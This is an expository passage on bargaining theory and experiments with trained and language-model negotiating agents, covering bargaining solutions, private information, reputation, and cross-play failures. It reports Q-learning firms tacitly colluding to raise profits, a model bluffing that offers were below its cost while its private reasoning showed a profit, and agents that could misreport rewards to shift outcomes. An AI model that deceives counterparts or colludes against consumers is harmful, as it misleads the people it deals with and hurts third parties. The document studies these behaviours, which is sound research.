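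Both agents' values came from the same random distribution, so almost any bargaining solution would give them equal results on average. Individual games are asymmetric and could distinguish between the solutions. In one game that Cao and colleagues report, the agents had 5 peppers, 5 cherries and 1 strawberry to divide. A pepper, a cherry and a strawberry were worth 8, 7 and 1 points to A, and 8, 3 and 2 points to B. A opened by asking for four strawberries, although there was only one. Three proposals later, B asked for four peppers and one cherry, which would give B 35 points and leave A with 37.

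If the agents could choose between divisions by lottery, the Nash solution would give them 38.5 points each, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give A 44 and B 33. B's last proposal is closer to the Nash solution, though it wastes about five points. One illustrative game proves nothing, but repeating the calculation over thousands of games could show which solution fits best.

Chang compared outcomes with the Nash solution. A neural agent and its opponent divided three issues and could split each in any proportion. The issues were worth 1, 2 and 3 points to the neural agent and 3, 2 and 1 to the opponent. In the Nash solution, each side keeps the issue it values most and they split the 2-point issue equally, so each gets 4 of a possible 6 points.

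The neural agent learned to settle near this point in only four moves against a *tit-for-tat* program that matched its concessions, estimated what it valued, and made offers as attractive to it as possible. The neural agent learned to take both the second and third issues, for a score of 5–3, against a simpler tit-for-tat program that adjusted its offers without this estimate. With its two best ways of generating offers, it also averaged about 5 points against a program that conceded steadily over time.

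These differences suggest that the opponents' programming mattered more than any tendency of neural networks to find the Nash solution. The setup also couldn't distinguish the Nash solution from other bargaining solutions. The two sides' values mirror each other, so Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal division also predict 4–4, and a 5–3 split has the same total.

### Refusing to agree in self-play

Chang also trained two neural networks together, one making offers on the three issues and the other deciding whether to accept. At first, the accepting network accepted whatever it was offered. Just over halfway through training, it began letting negotiations fail, which gave both sides −1. The offering network then made offers that were better for the accepting network.

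Subgame perfection rules out this threat, but the threat worked because the proposer adapts to how often its partner actually refuses. The threat to reject counteroffers in Kamp and colleagues' two-round game worked for the same reason.

Another of Chang's examples is less convincing. The surplus grew by 30% per round, and proposers could offer either half of it or a tenth. The agents waited almost until the 20-round deadline, by which time a surplus of 1 had grown to 146. Chang interprets this as cooperation that departs from backward induction and compares it to the *centipede game*, in which either player can end play early by taking the larger share.

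In bargaining, a player can't take anything unless the other agrees. A player that keeps 90% in the final round gets 131 points, while the entire surplus one round earlier is 112, so waiting is also optimal under backward induction. Play departed from backward induction mainly in the final split, where the proposer offered half about 53% of the time, although a tenth would have been enough for a responder that cared only about points.

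### Choosing the solution in advance

Cao and colleagues also trained *prosocial* agents, whose reward was the sum of both sides' gains. When these agents could exchange strings of arbitrary symbols, they achieved 99% of the largest possible sum. The second agent learned to signal its values, and the first used them to work out a division. Self-interested agents with the same channel mostly repeated a single symbol and achieved 75%.

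Prosocial agents could score well without solving the problem of dividing the surplus, because their reward depended on the total. They achieved 95% of the largest possible sum without communicating, and one way to do well was for one agent to take every item it valued. This reward gave them no reason to protect their own shares, which a self-interested agent could exploit. In one experiment, a self-interested agent trained with a community of ten agents, five of them prosocial, and could tell its partners apart. When it moved first and exchanged only proposals, it got practically everything it valued from the prosocial ones.

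The Nash product is a safer training target than the sum because it drops to zero if either side gains nothing. Li and colleagues used it in Deal or No Deal with a method called *policy-space response oracles*. The method keeps a growing collection of policies, chooses a mixture of them as opponents, trains a new policy against that mixture, and adds that policy to the collection. The researchers could choose the mixture that maximized the Nash product. They could also have an agent score outcomes by multiplying both sides' points, instead of counting only its own, when it searched ahead through possible moves.

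They then selected five agents to play people for real money. The items were worth 10 points in total to each side. The "fair" agent, which used the Nash product in its search, achieved the highest product of average scores among the five. It earned 5.98 points per game and its human partners earned 7.39. A deep Q-network trained in self-play on its own reward earned 6.50 and its partners earned 5.86. Pairs of people averaged 6.93 points each and reached agreement in 99.8% of games, compared with 96.2% when people played the agents.

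The deep Q-networks did much worse when they negotiated with each other. The product of their average scores was 23.5, or about 4.8 points each. For a "cooperative" agent that also used the Nash product in its search, the product was 44.5 with its own kind, or about 6.7 points each. So training for individual reward did not lead these networks to the Nash solution, even though both sides could have done much better. But Li and colleagues chose the agents from more than 100 that differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Nash product.

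When a designer rewards agents for the Nash product, a high product shows that the training worked, but it is no evidence that bargainers would find the Nash solution on their own. The score can also be high when individual games are lopsided, because it multiplies the agents' average payoffs. Two agents that alternate between 10–0 and 0–10 splits would average 5 each and score 25, although the product in every game is zero.

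### Dividing profits without making offers

*The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (Martin, Normann and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that were not told how to divide the gains from collusion. Each agent is a tabular Q-learner that controls one of two firms. In every round, both firms choose how much to produce, and the price is 91 minus their total output. If both limit production, both can earn more than under ordinary competition, but each earns more when the other does most of the limiting.

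The firms face a bargaining problem even though they never make offers. Many pairs of outputs would benefit both firms, but each prefers a different pair. Producing too much is similar to demanding too much, since it lowers the price for both. Each firm sees what both produced in the previous round, so it can punish its rival for raising output.

Martin and colleagues tested seven pairs of costs, from 19 each to 1 and 37, with 1,000 simulations for each pair. The profits were close to Pareto-efficient. A rule called *equal relative gains*, under which each firm's profit is the same multiple of its disagreement profit, described the results best. For example, if the disagreement profits are 400 and 100, the firms' profits should have a ratio of 4 to 1.

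Kalai-Smorodinsky also adjusts for differences between the firms, but it compares each firm's gain with the most that firm could have gained. Equal relative gains does not use that maximum, and it is undefined when both disagreement profits are zero, as in the example of A and B dividing computing time.

The firms never formally disagree, so Martin and colleagues considered two possible disagreement points. One is the profit under ordinary competition. The other is the *min-max* profit, the most a firm can earn if its rival produces the maximum of 45 units. With costs of 10 and 28, the rules give these profits:

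| Rule | Disagreement point | Low-cost firm | High-cost firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | – | 1,089 | 225 |
| Equal relative gains | Min-max | 1,144 | 286 |
| Equal relative gains | Competition | 1,206 | 249 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Min-max | 863 | 454 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Competition | 1,136 | 291 |
| Nash | Competition | 1,168 | 272 |
| Equal profits | – | 610 | 610 |

Equal relative gains with min-max profits and Kalai-Smorodinsky with competitive profits are almost identical here. They fit the firms' combined profits about equally well across the seven cases, with average squared errors of 654 and 823, compared with 145,750 for equal profits. When Martin and colleagues tried a different set of costs, Kalai-Smorodinsky did better, with an error of 309 against 1,626 for equal relative gains. They didn't test Nash's formula, which gives similar profits in the example. Nash's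 proof also assumes that the set of possible outcomes is convex, which isn't true here unless the firms can take turns as sole producer. The results are good evidence against equal profits, but much weaker evidence for one of these formulas over the others.

Without memory of the previous round, the firms' profits fell to nearly the competitive level. With memory, neither firm could gain from the most tempting one-round change in output in more than 60% of simulations, after accounting for the rival's response. In the rest, at least one firm could gain, so those pairs had not reached an equilibrium.

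Equilibrium theory can't explain why the firms chose this division. Garrido-Merchán describes a theorem that sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can sustain almost any outcome that gives each more than its min-max payoff. He therefore sees cooperation between agents in such a game as evidence about the learning algorithm more than about the game.

Firms that use Q-learning have no means of aiming for equal profits, because multiplying all of one firm's profits by ten wouldn't change which of its actions looks best. A useful further test would be to give one firm a fixed subsidy in every round. This would raise that firm's disagreement profit and so change the division under equal relative gains, but not under Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky. Because the firm would get the subsidy whatever it produced, its choices shouldn't change, apart from effects on early learning. If they didn't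 change, equal relative gains would fit the original profits without being the principle that produced them.

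## Bargaining without common knowledge

A bargainer may be unsure what a deal is worth to the other side, whether the other side is rational, or which convention it follows. Conventions clash mainly when agents have trained separately, as when two agents have each learned to demand 6 of 10 units. Uncertainty about values and rationality is more basic, because it can cause delays and impasses even between bargainers who reason perfectly.

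### Why private values cause impasses

Suppose giving up an item costs a seller $c$, and a buyer values it at $v$. Each knows only its own number, but both know that the two numbers are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A deal would benefit both sides whenever $v$ is greater than $c$, but the seller gains by appearing to have a high cost, and the buyer by appearing to have a low value.

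Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining rules can fully solve this problem without outside money. Their theorem covers risk-neutral traders whose cost and value are independent and can fall anywhere in two ranges that overlap. Whatever the rules, no equilibrium meets all of these conditions:

- The two sides trade whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's cost, and never when it is lower.
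- Neither side, knowing its own number, expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal subsidizes it.

The uniform example shows why. If every beneficial trade takes place, a buyer with value $v$ trades with probability $v$, the chance that the seller's cost is lower. This buyer could imitate a buyer whose value is 0.01 lower, and it would gain 0.01 more than that buyer from every trade. To remove this incentive, the buyer's expected gain must rise with its value at a rate of $v$, which adds up to at least $v^2/2$. Buyers must therefore expect at least 1/6 on average, and by the same argument so must sellers. But the average gain from trade is only 1/6 for both sides together, so an outsider would have to contribute at least another 1/6.

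Adding rounds or messages doesn't help. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both sides for their private values and then play their equilibrium strategies for them. The outcome would be the same, and neither side would have a reason to lie to the mediator. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore needed to consider only procedures in which both sides report honestly.

The theorem can fail if only a few values are possible. In one of their examples, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4, and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, with equal probability. Trading at a price of 2 whenever both sides are willing is efficient. An experiment that gives learning agents only a few possible values may therefore make the problem look easier than it is.

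### Trading only when the gap is wide

In a game that Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed, the buyer and seller name prices at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. With uniform values, one equilibrium has these strategies:

$$\text{ask} = \tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{4}, \qquad \text{bid} = \tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}.$$

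Bids in this equilibrium are spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. If a seller raises its ask $a$ slightly, the price rises by half the increase whenever the bid still meets the ask. But the seller loses a profit of $a-c$ whenever the bid is now just below the ask. These effects balance when $(3/4-a)/2 = a-c$, which gives the seller's formula. The buyer's formula follows in the same way.

The two sides trade only if the buyer's value $v$ exceeds the seller's cost $c$ by at least 1/4. With a cost of 0.3 and a value of 0.6, the seller asks 0.45 and the buyer bids 0.483, so they trade at the midpoint, 0.467. With a cost of 0.4 and the same value, the seller asks 0.517 and there is no deal, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have benefited both.

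To find the cost of these impasses, let $g$ be the gap $v-c$. Its density is $1-g$ for positive gaps, so the expected gain from trade is

$$\int_{1/4}^{1} g(1-g)\,dg = \frac{9}{64}.$$

Trading at every positive gap would give 1/6, so the equilibrium captures 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%. It misses 7/16 of beneficial deals, or about 44%, and these have the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no equilibrium of any voluntary, unsubsidized procedure does better in this example. Some impasses are therefore rational, and missing 44% of beneficial deals wouldn't by itself show that two agents had bargained badly.

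*Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes uncountably many other equilibria, with efficiencies from this maximum down to zero. For example, both sides could accept only a price of 0.5 and trade whenever the seller's cost is below it and the buyer's value is above it, which captures 75% of the possible gains. People seem to come closer to the formulas above. In *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998), individual bids and asks over 50 rounds agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium.

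Rational bargainers who can keep talking may use delay to learn how much the other side values a deal. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* models bargainers who reveal this information gradually, and faster when they lose more by waiting.

### When the other side may be obstinate

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) studies bargaining when each side is unsure whether the other will compromise. In the model, both sides know what the surplus is worth, but each has a small chance of being an *obstinate type*, which always demands the same share and accepts nothing less. A rational side can imitate this type.

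If offers come in quick succession, a side that reveals it is rational concedes almost immediately, because the other side might still be obstinate. Each side therefore holds to its demand and waits for the other to give in. In the lecture notes *Bargaining and Reputation*, Levin (2006) gives a short derivation of how quickly the sides give in.

Suppose A and B both demand 0.6 of the surplus and discount payoffs at a rate of 0.1 per period. A can concede now and take the remaining 0.4. Waiting for a short time $dt$ costs A $0.1 \times 0.4\,dt$. But if B concedes in that time, A gets 0.6, which is 0.2 more. If B concedes at rate $\lambda$, the expected benefit of waiting is $0.2\lambda\,dt$. A is willing both to wait and to concede only if the cost and benefit are equal:

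$$0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.2\lambda, \qquad \lambda = 0.2.$$

B concedes at the rate $r_A(1-\alpha_B)/(\alpha_A+\alpha_B-1)$, where $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ are the two agents' demands and $r_A$ is A's discount rate. A would never concede while B was conceding faster than this, and would concede at once if B were slower.

Suppose each side has a 1% chance of being obstinate. Only rational sides concede, so the longer a side holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. The probability reaches about 7% after 10 periods and 55% after 20. After 23 periods it reaches 100%, because any rational side would have conceded by then.

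A rational side gets 0.4 by conceding at the start. It is indifferent between that and waiting, so its expected payoff is also 0.4, even though it sometimes ends up with 0.6. The two sides together expect 0.8, and delay wastes most of the remaining 0.2. With the same single obstinate type on both sides, equally matched rational bargainers each expect 0.4 however far the chance of obstinacy falls below 1%.

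Small differences in that chance can greatly change the split. Suppose A still has a 1% chance of being obstinate, but B has only a 0.1% chance. In equilibrium, both must become certain of the other's obstinacy at the same moment, because a rational side concedes as soon as it is certain. B would take longer to convince A, so it concedes at the start with probability 0.9. If it doesn't, A's estimate of the chance that B is obstinate rises from 0.1% to 1%, which matches B's estimate for A, and they continue on equal terms. At the start, A therefore expects 0.58, while B still expects 0.4.

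When each side can imitate many different obstinate types, delay disappears as the chance of obstinacy approaches zero. Abreu and Gul show that the shares then become inversely proportional to the sides' discount rates. If A's rate is 0.05 and B's is 0.1, A gets two thirds, which is also Rubinstein's prediction when rounds are very short. Levin describes how Abreu and Pearce later extended this work to bargainers whose actions affect each other while they disagree. Such games otherwise allow many outcomes, but a small chance of commitment again leads to a particular Nash solution.

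*Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory and found that people did imitate the obstinate types the experimenters had introduced.

### When obstinacy pays

Abreu and Gul take obstinate types as given. Ellingsen (1997) offers one evolutionary explanation of where they come from. An obstinate agent does well if enough of its partners recognize it and give way, and one that demands exactly half can also reach agreement with others like itself.

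Ellingsen's responsive agents recognize an obstinate partner immediately, so they lose nothing to delay, whereas Abreu and Gul's bargainers can only find out whether a partner is obstinate by waiting. If a developer gives a software agent a high fixed threshold, the agent benefits only if its partners give way, and they may not do so until they have seen it refuse many times.

### Assumptions that trained agents still break

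These theories drop one kind of common knowledge but keep others. Myerson and Satterthwaite's traders agree on how likely each cost and value is. Abreu and Gul's bargainers have common knowledge of the discount rates and of the probability of each obstinate type. A trained agent's implicit beliefs come from its training partners, and another agent may have trained with very different partners.

Suppose A and B each behave as if their own chance of being obstinate were 1% and the other's only 0.1%. Each expects a 90% chance that the other will concede immediately. Neither does, and both then wait for a concession that they wrongly think is likely.

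Abreu and Gul's equilibrium also requires rational players to concede at exact rates. B must concede at a rate that keeps A indifferent between conceding and waiting, and that rate depends on A's discount rate. But B is indifferent too, so it earns the same if it concedes a little faster or slower. A reward based only on B's share therefore gives B no reason to learn the exact rate.

Habits can also let trained agents do better than rational traders, because the limit Myerson and Satterthwaite proved applies only to equilibria. If two agents always name their true cost and value in Chatterjee and Samuelson's game, they complete every beneficial trade. But a buyer facing an honest seller does best to bid two thirds of its value, which raises its expected gain by a third. If the buyer keeps learning and the seller doesn't, some beneficial trades will again fail.

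### Language models with one private fact

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared how language models bargain with an equilibrium that allows for private information. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Each unit cost the seller 30, and the buyer could resell it for 60. Only the buyer knew whether its average demand was 80 units or 40, and the seller considered both equally likely. Both sides' prompts included everything else, including the two discount factors.

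The benchmark was a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side plays a best reply given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly from the offers. If the buyer starts, its offer reveals its demand and the sides agree at once. If the seller starts, a high-demand buyer accepts immediately, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

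In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations but took 2.98 rounds on average. They captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before discounting. After discounting, they kept only 66.2%, compared with 96.4% in the benchmark.

Patience changed the splits in the predicted direction, but by much less than predicted. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, the buyer got 40.2% of the surplus, compared with about 13% in the benchmark. With the factors reversed, the buyer got 70.9%, compared with about 91%. The buyer's private knowledge of the demand should matter little here, because if both sides knew the demand, Rubinstein's formula would give the buyer similar shares of about 11% in the first case and 89% in the second, averaged over who starts.

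Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share to patience, but the four factors in their analysis together explained only about 15% of the total variation. The choice of model also made a large difference. Averaged over all conditions, the buyer got 37.9% when GPT-5.2 played itself, 53.9% when Gemini 3 Pro did and 91.4% when Qwen3-Max did.

The models also made poor use of the information in each other's offers. Sellers that moved first asked for an average of 60.5 units, close to the midpoint of the two demand levels, whereas the benchmark calls for an offer that separates high-demand from low-demand buyers. High-demand buyers sometimes posed as low-demand ones, but they did this least when they were impatient, while in the benchmark impatient buyers do it most.

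Some models failed a more basic test of rationality by agreeing to contracts that lost them money. For the weakest model from each company, 19.2% of negotiations ended in such a contract, despite instructions to refuse them. None of the three strongest models agreed to one when negotiating with a copy of itself.

Liang and Xu always kept the buyer's demand private, so their results can't show how much this secrecy contributed to the delays and the more equal splits.

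### Giving both sides more information

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) varied what language models knew while keeping the rules and instructions the same. They tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, mostly against copies of themselves. In the bargaining experiment, a buyer and a seller negotiated a price. Both knew that the seller's cost and the buyer's value were drawn from a uniform distribution between 20 and 100. At the lowest level of disclosure, each side knew only its own number. With *coarse* information, each also knew that a mutually profitable price existed. With *full* information, each knew both numbers.

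The researchers used 15 pairs of costs and values, and let the seller start in one negotiation and the buyer in another. Each negotiation was limited to two, four or six messages, and the last message could only accept or refuse, so the two-message version is an ultimatum game. Delay carried no penalty, and the side that started could always make the last offer. Under full information, backward induction therefore gives the starting side the whole surplus at every message limit.

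The results for GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 under full information can be compared directly with this prediction. The shares are averages over negotiations that ended in agreement:

| Model | Message limit | Seller's share when seller starts | Seller's share when buyer starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward induction | 2, 4 or 6 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 97.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6 | 74.5% | 32.6% |
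| Grok 4.7 | 6 | 98.7% | 17.4% |

With coarse information and two messages, GPT-5.1 sellers got 68.8% when they started and 27.4% when they didn't. Full information therefore moved the split almost all the way to the prediction, far from the 40% to 50% that people usually offer. Telling the models in their instructions that equality and fairness earned no extra reward probably helped.

Longer conversations moved most models away from the predicted outcome, although in theory the extra messages should have made no difference. Erdogan and colleagues scored agreements with the Nash product, scaled so that an equal split scores 1 and a split that gives one side everything scores 0. Under full information, GPT-6 Sol's average score rose from 0.06 with two messages to 0.83 with six. If all its agreements had been alike, these scores would correspond to splits of about 98–2 and 71–29. Claude Opus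 5.5's score rose from 0.24 to 0.92.

Rational sides that know both numbers should always agree, and full information moved agreement rates closer to that prediction. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 70% to 93.3% with four messages, and Grok 4.7's rose from 80% to 100% with six. But these agreements were much less equal than before. Grok's average score among agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17.

A negotiation at the lowest level of disclosure shows how private values can prevent a deal. The seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4, and the buyer, GPT-5.1, had a value of 26.6. The buyer offered 23.3, then 25, then 26. Sonnet claimed that each offer was below its cost, although it had calculated in its private reasoning that 25 would give it a profit of 2.6. Bluffing can be rational while there is time for a better offer, but Sonnet gave up a profit of 3.6 by refusing 26 in the last message, when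 no better offer could follow.

Information was most useful to the side that could act on it. In the two-message game, when the seller made the offer, telling only the seller both numbers raised its average gain for all ten models compared with coarse information. When the buyer made the offer, the same information left the seller's average gain unchanged or lower for nine of the ten.

These tests didn't quite establish common knowledge. Under full information, the bargaining prompt gave each side both numbers but didn't say that the other side had also seen them. This matters little with two messages, because the proposer only needs to know what the responder will accept. With six messages, a side's best offer also depends on what it thinks the other side knows. The experiment tested each condition on only 15 pairs of values, chosen to include small, medium and large surpluses, so the averages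 don't describe random encounters.

Showing two agents each other's exact values had mixed effects when they traded several kinds of resource. With two resources, GPT-6 Sol's combined gains fell from 97.7% of the maximum when each agent saw only how the other ranked the resources to 90.8% when it saw exact values. Claude Sonnet 5's gains rose from 72.1% to 85.6%. Erdogan and colleagues also tested four models with a mediator, and exact values helped it propose nearly optimal trades. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite, because the experimenters gave the mediator the true values and nobody had to persuade the traders to reveal them.

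Full information hurt results most in a *double auction*, where three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. The auction paired the highest bids with the lowest asks, and a pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask. With coarse information, everyone knew the ranking of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs. Nine of the ten models did worse when they were also given the exact numbers. Claude Opus 5.5's share of the possible gains fell from 94.6% to 64.1%, and Grok 4.7's fell from 97.4% to 62.1%.

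The auction still paired buyers and sellers who could gain from trading, but their prices were often incompatible. With exact numbers, sellers set their prices further above their costs in every model, and buyers bid further below their values in nine models. Unlike the bargaining prompt, the auction prompt said that everyone could see the numbers, so it came closer to common knowledge.

This result is consistent with equilibrium theory. A buyer and a seller who know each other's numbers and name prices at the same time are effectively playing a Nash demand game, where incompatible demands can also be an equilibrium. Each side can work out from the exact numbers how much there is to demand, but not which price the other side expects.

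## Incompatible demands between agents trained separately

Agents that do perfectly in self-play can still do badly in cross-play. Suppose many developers each train a pair of agents, A and B, to divide 10 units in the Nash demand game. A third of the pairs settle on 4–6, a third on 5–5 and a third on 6–4, so every pair always divides all 10 units. If an A instead meets a B from a randomly chosen other pair, their demands are incompatible a third of the time, which leaves both with nothing, and leave units unclaimed another third of the time. Together they average 6.2 units instead of 10.

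A *cross-play matrix* shows such mismatches by listing how well each policy does with every other. *ConventionPlay* (2026), a study of collaborating agents, used one to find distinct clusters of compatible policies.

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges gives a reason to expect separately trained agents to make incompatible demands. Failing to agree usually lowers an agent's reward in training, so it learns to do well with partners like the ones it meets there. The habits it learns may depend on the random starting weights of its network or on incidental features of its training. Torges compares this to evidence from people, whose average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies, but usually only from 42% to 48% among Western university students. Torges considers the evidence on bargaining between members of different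 cultures weak, because distrust of strangers could also explain their failures to agree.

Agents trained separately can still coordinate well. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five independent training runs did almost as well with each other as with partners from their own run. But drivers mostly need to follow the same convention, and which one they follow matters much less to them than to bargainers, who get a different share under each convention.

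### Different ideas of a fair split

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) argue that agents can clash even if every developer wants a fair outcome. A developer can train an agent to maximize a *welfare function*, a formula that ranks outcomes by combining both sides' gains, for example by adding or multiplying them. If two developers choose functions that rank different outcomes highest, their agents are in *normative disagreement*.

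The smallest game in the study is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones. The first number in each cell is A's payoff:

| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The players could also toss a coin that both can see. Three common welfare functions then recommend three different outcomes:

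| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Coin toss | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also picks the coin toss, which gives each player three quarters of the most it could get.

Some efficient outcomes cannot be justified by any impartial welfare function. Suppose players A and B must choose between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), with A's payoff listed first. An impartial welfare function gives the same score if the players swap payoffs, so it ranks (15, 10) equally with (10, 15). Since (10, 15) is better for both players than (1, 11), no impartial function that satisfies efficiency can recommend (1, 11). B may still prefer (1, 11), but only out of self-interest.

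In the symmetric version, one concert gives the two players payoffs of 3 and 2, the other gives them 2 and 3, and every impartial function selects the coin toss. A test on symmetric games could therefore miss normative disagreement entirely.

### Testing agents with strangers

Stastny and colleagues trained agents on four games. Two of them, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have a single obvious form of cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the Coin Game, players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. Another of the four is the asymmetric concert game, played repeatedly.

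The fourth is an asymmetric Coin Game on a grid, with a red and a blue agent. Two coins appear at a time. The agents can collect the *cooperation coin* only by stepping on it together, while only the agent of the matching colour can collect the *disagreement coin*. Always collecting the cooperation coin gives the highest total, but one agent benefits more. Under a welfare function that also values equality, the other agent can occasionally take a disagreement coin without being punished.

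The researchers used two learning algorithms. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, or LOLA, takes into account that the partner is learning too. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the parameters of the two policies and $V_A$ and $V_B$ their expected returns, A updates its policy by

$$\theta_A \leftarrow \theta_A + \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_A}V_A + \alpha\eta\,\bigl(\nabla_{\theta_B}V_A\bigr)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_A}\nabla_{\theta_B}V_B .$$

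The first added term is the ordinary step toward a higher return for A. The second estimates how A's change will alter B's next step, and how that will affect A's return. The constants $\alpha$ and $\eta$ set the step sizes. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, so any idea of fairness has to emerge from training.

*Approximate Markov tit-for-tat* trains a pair of cooperative policies to maximize a chosen function of both sides' rewards, and a separate punishment policy to minimize the partner's reward. During play, the agent estimates how much its partner gains by departing from the cooperative policy and punishes what it takes to be betrayal. Stastny and colleagues trained some of these agents on the sum of the rewards and others on an *inequity-averse* function, which subtracts a penalty for differences between the two sides' recent rewards.

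They needed a measure of success that didn't favour either idea of fairness. For a pair of policies $\pi$, with $\pi^d$ standing for a complete failure to cooperate, they used

$$\text{score}(\pi)=\max_{w}\;\frac{w(\pi)-w(\pi^d)}{\max_{\pi'}w(\pi')-w(\pi^d)},$$

where $w$ ranges over the welfare functions in the experiment. If those were the sum and the minimum, Bach would score 1 by the first, Stravinsky would score 1 by the second, and a permanent mismatch would score 0. The score therefore shows whether the agents reached some reasonable agreement, but not who benefited more.

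In the two games with a single form of cooperation, agents typically cooperated with agents from other runs as well as with their training partners. In the concert game, LOLA reached different efficient outcomes in different runs, and agents from different runs often failed to coordinate. Across the two bargaining games, scores dropped mildly when agents from separate runs shared a welfare function and sharply when their welfare functions differed.

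The scores for tit-for-tat agents from separate runs in the asymmetric Coin Game show that the direction of the mismatch matters:

| First agent trained on | Second agent trained on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Sum | 0.82 |
| Inequity-averse | Inequity-averse | 0.95 |
| Sum | Inequity-averse | 0.12 |
| Inequity-averse | Sum | 0.92 |

One mismatched pairing failed almost completely, while the other did better than two agents both trained on the sum. The rules of the game suggest why. If the agent that benefits less from the cooperation coin takes disagreement coins and its partner punishes it for that, the two clash. Stastny and colleagues saw tit-for-tat agents punish actions that served another welfare function. If the two welfare functions are swapped, the disadvantaged agent leaves the disagreement coins alone, even though its partner would tolerate it taking them. Each agent then expects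 less than the other is willing to give, like two agents that both ask for 4 of 10 units. So normative disagreement causes an impasse mainly when each side's principle favours that side.

These results leave out some of the agents' failures. In the concert game, some tit-for-tat agents trained to maximize the sum of payoffs settled on Stravinsky, and the researchers discarded them. Agents trained on the same welfare function can evidently still settle on different conventions, so keeping those agents would probably have made matching pairs look worse. The comparison for LOLA in the asymmetric Coin Game is also weak. Nearly all its runs favoured equality, so the researchers labelled the runs slightly closer to the greatest total payoff "utilitarian" and found little extra failure when they paired agents from the two groups.

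### The cost of being flexible

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each tit-for-tat agent a set of welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with one function from its set. If its partner seems to be following a different one, the agent picks again at random, and it punishes only what it still regards as betrayal. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common.

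Often, only one agent needed to be flexible. In the asymmetric Coin Game pairing that scored 0.12, the score rose to 0.91 if the first agent could use both functions and to 0.69 if only the second could. Long lists of functions would slow the search, though. If both agents draw at random from the same ten functions, they can expect nine mismatches before they agree.

The disadvantage is that a flexible agent gives way to a rigid one. Suppose that in the concert game a rigid A follows only the sum, a rigid B follows only the minimum, and a flexible agent accepts both. If both agents are flexible, A averages 3 and B averages 1.5, ignoring the time they spend searching. If only A is rigid, A gets 4 and B gets 1. If only B is rigid, each gets 2, and if both are rigid, they get nothing. Each developer therefore wants a rigid agent if the other's is flexible, and a flexible agent if the other's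 is rigid. This is another bargaining problem, and the developers can fail to solve it in the same way as their agents.

Stastny and colleagues also argue that no policy design can avoid this trade-off. Suppose A's policy and B's policy form an equilibrium in which they always choose Bach. B then can't gain by insisting on Stravinsky, so insisting must earn it, on average, no more than the 1 per round it gets from Bach. If A gave way, B would get 2, so a policy that gives way to an insistent B can't be part of an equilibrium that leads to Bach. By the same argument, A can average at most 2 per round by insisting on Bach against a partner whose policy belongs to a Stravinsky equilibrium.

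Outcomes can be even worse than these limits require when agents punish without forgiving. Stastny and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, agents with different welfare functions can end up punishing each other permanently, even though each would have cooperated fully with a partner that shared its welfare function.

*ConventionPlay* describes a trained agent that tests its partner's flexibility. The agent keeps signalling a more valuable convention if it detects that its partner can adapt, and it does about as well as other methods with partners that can't. Both sides gain from this in a collaborative task, but in bargaining, an agent with the same skill could hold out for its preferred split against flexible partners and give way to inflexible ones.

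The experiments also assume that each agent knows the other's rewards. The exact version of LOLA needs them during training, and tit-for-tat needs them during play as well. If agents have to report their own rewards, they may have a reason to lie. In the concert game, B could triple the payoffs it reports. The sum would then be 7 for Bach and 8 for Stravinsky, so an agent that maximizes the sum would switch to Stravinsky, B's favourite. This lie wouldn't affect an agent that maximizes the product, because Nash's solution doesn't depend on the units of either side's payoffs.

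### Newer cross-play tests

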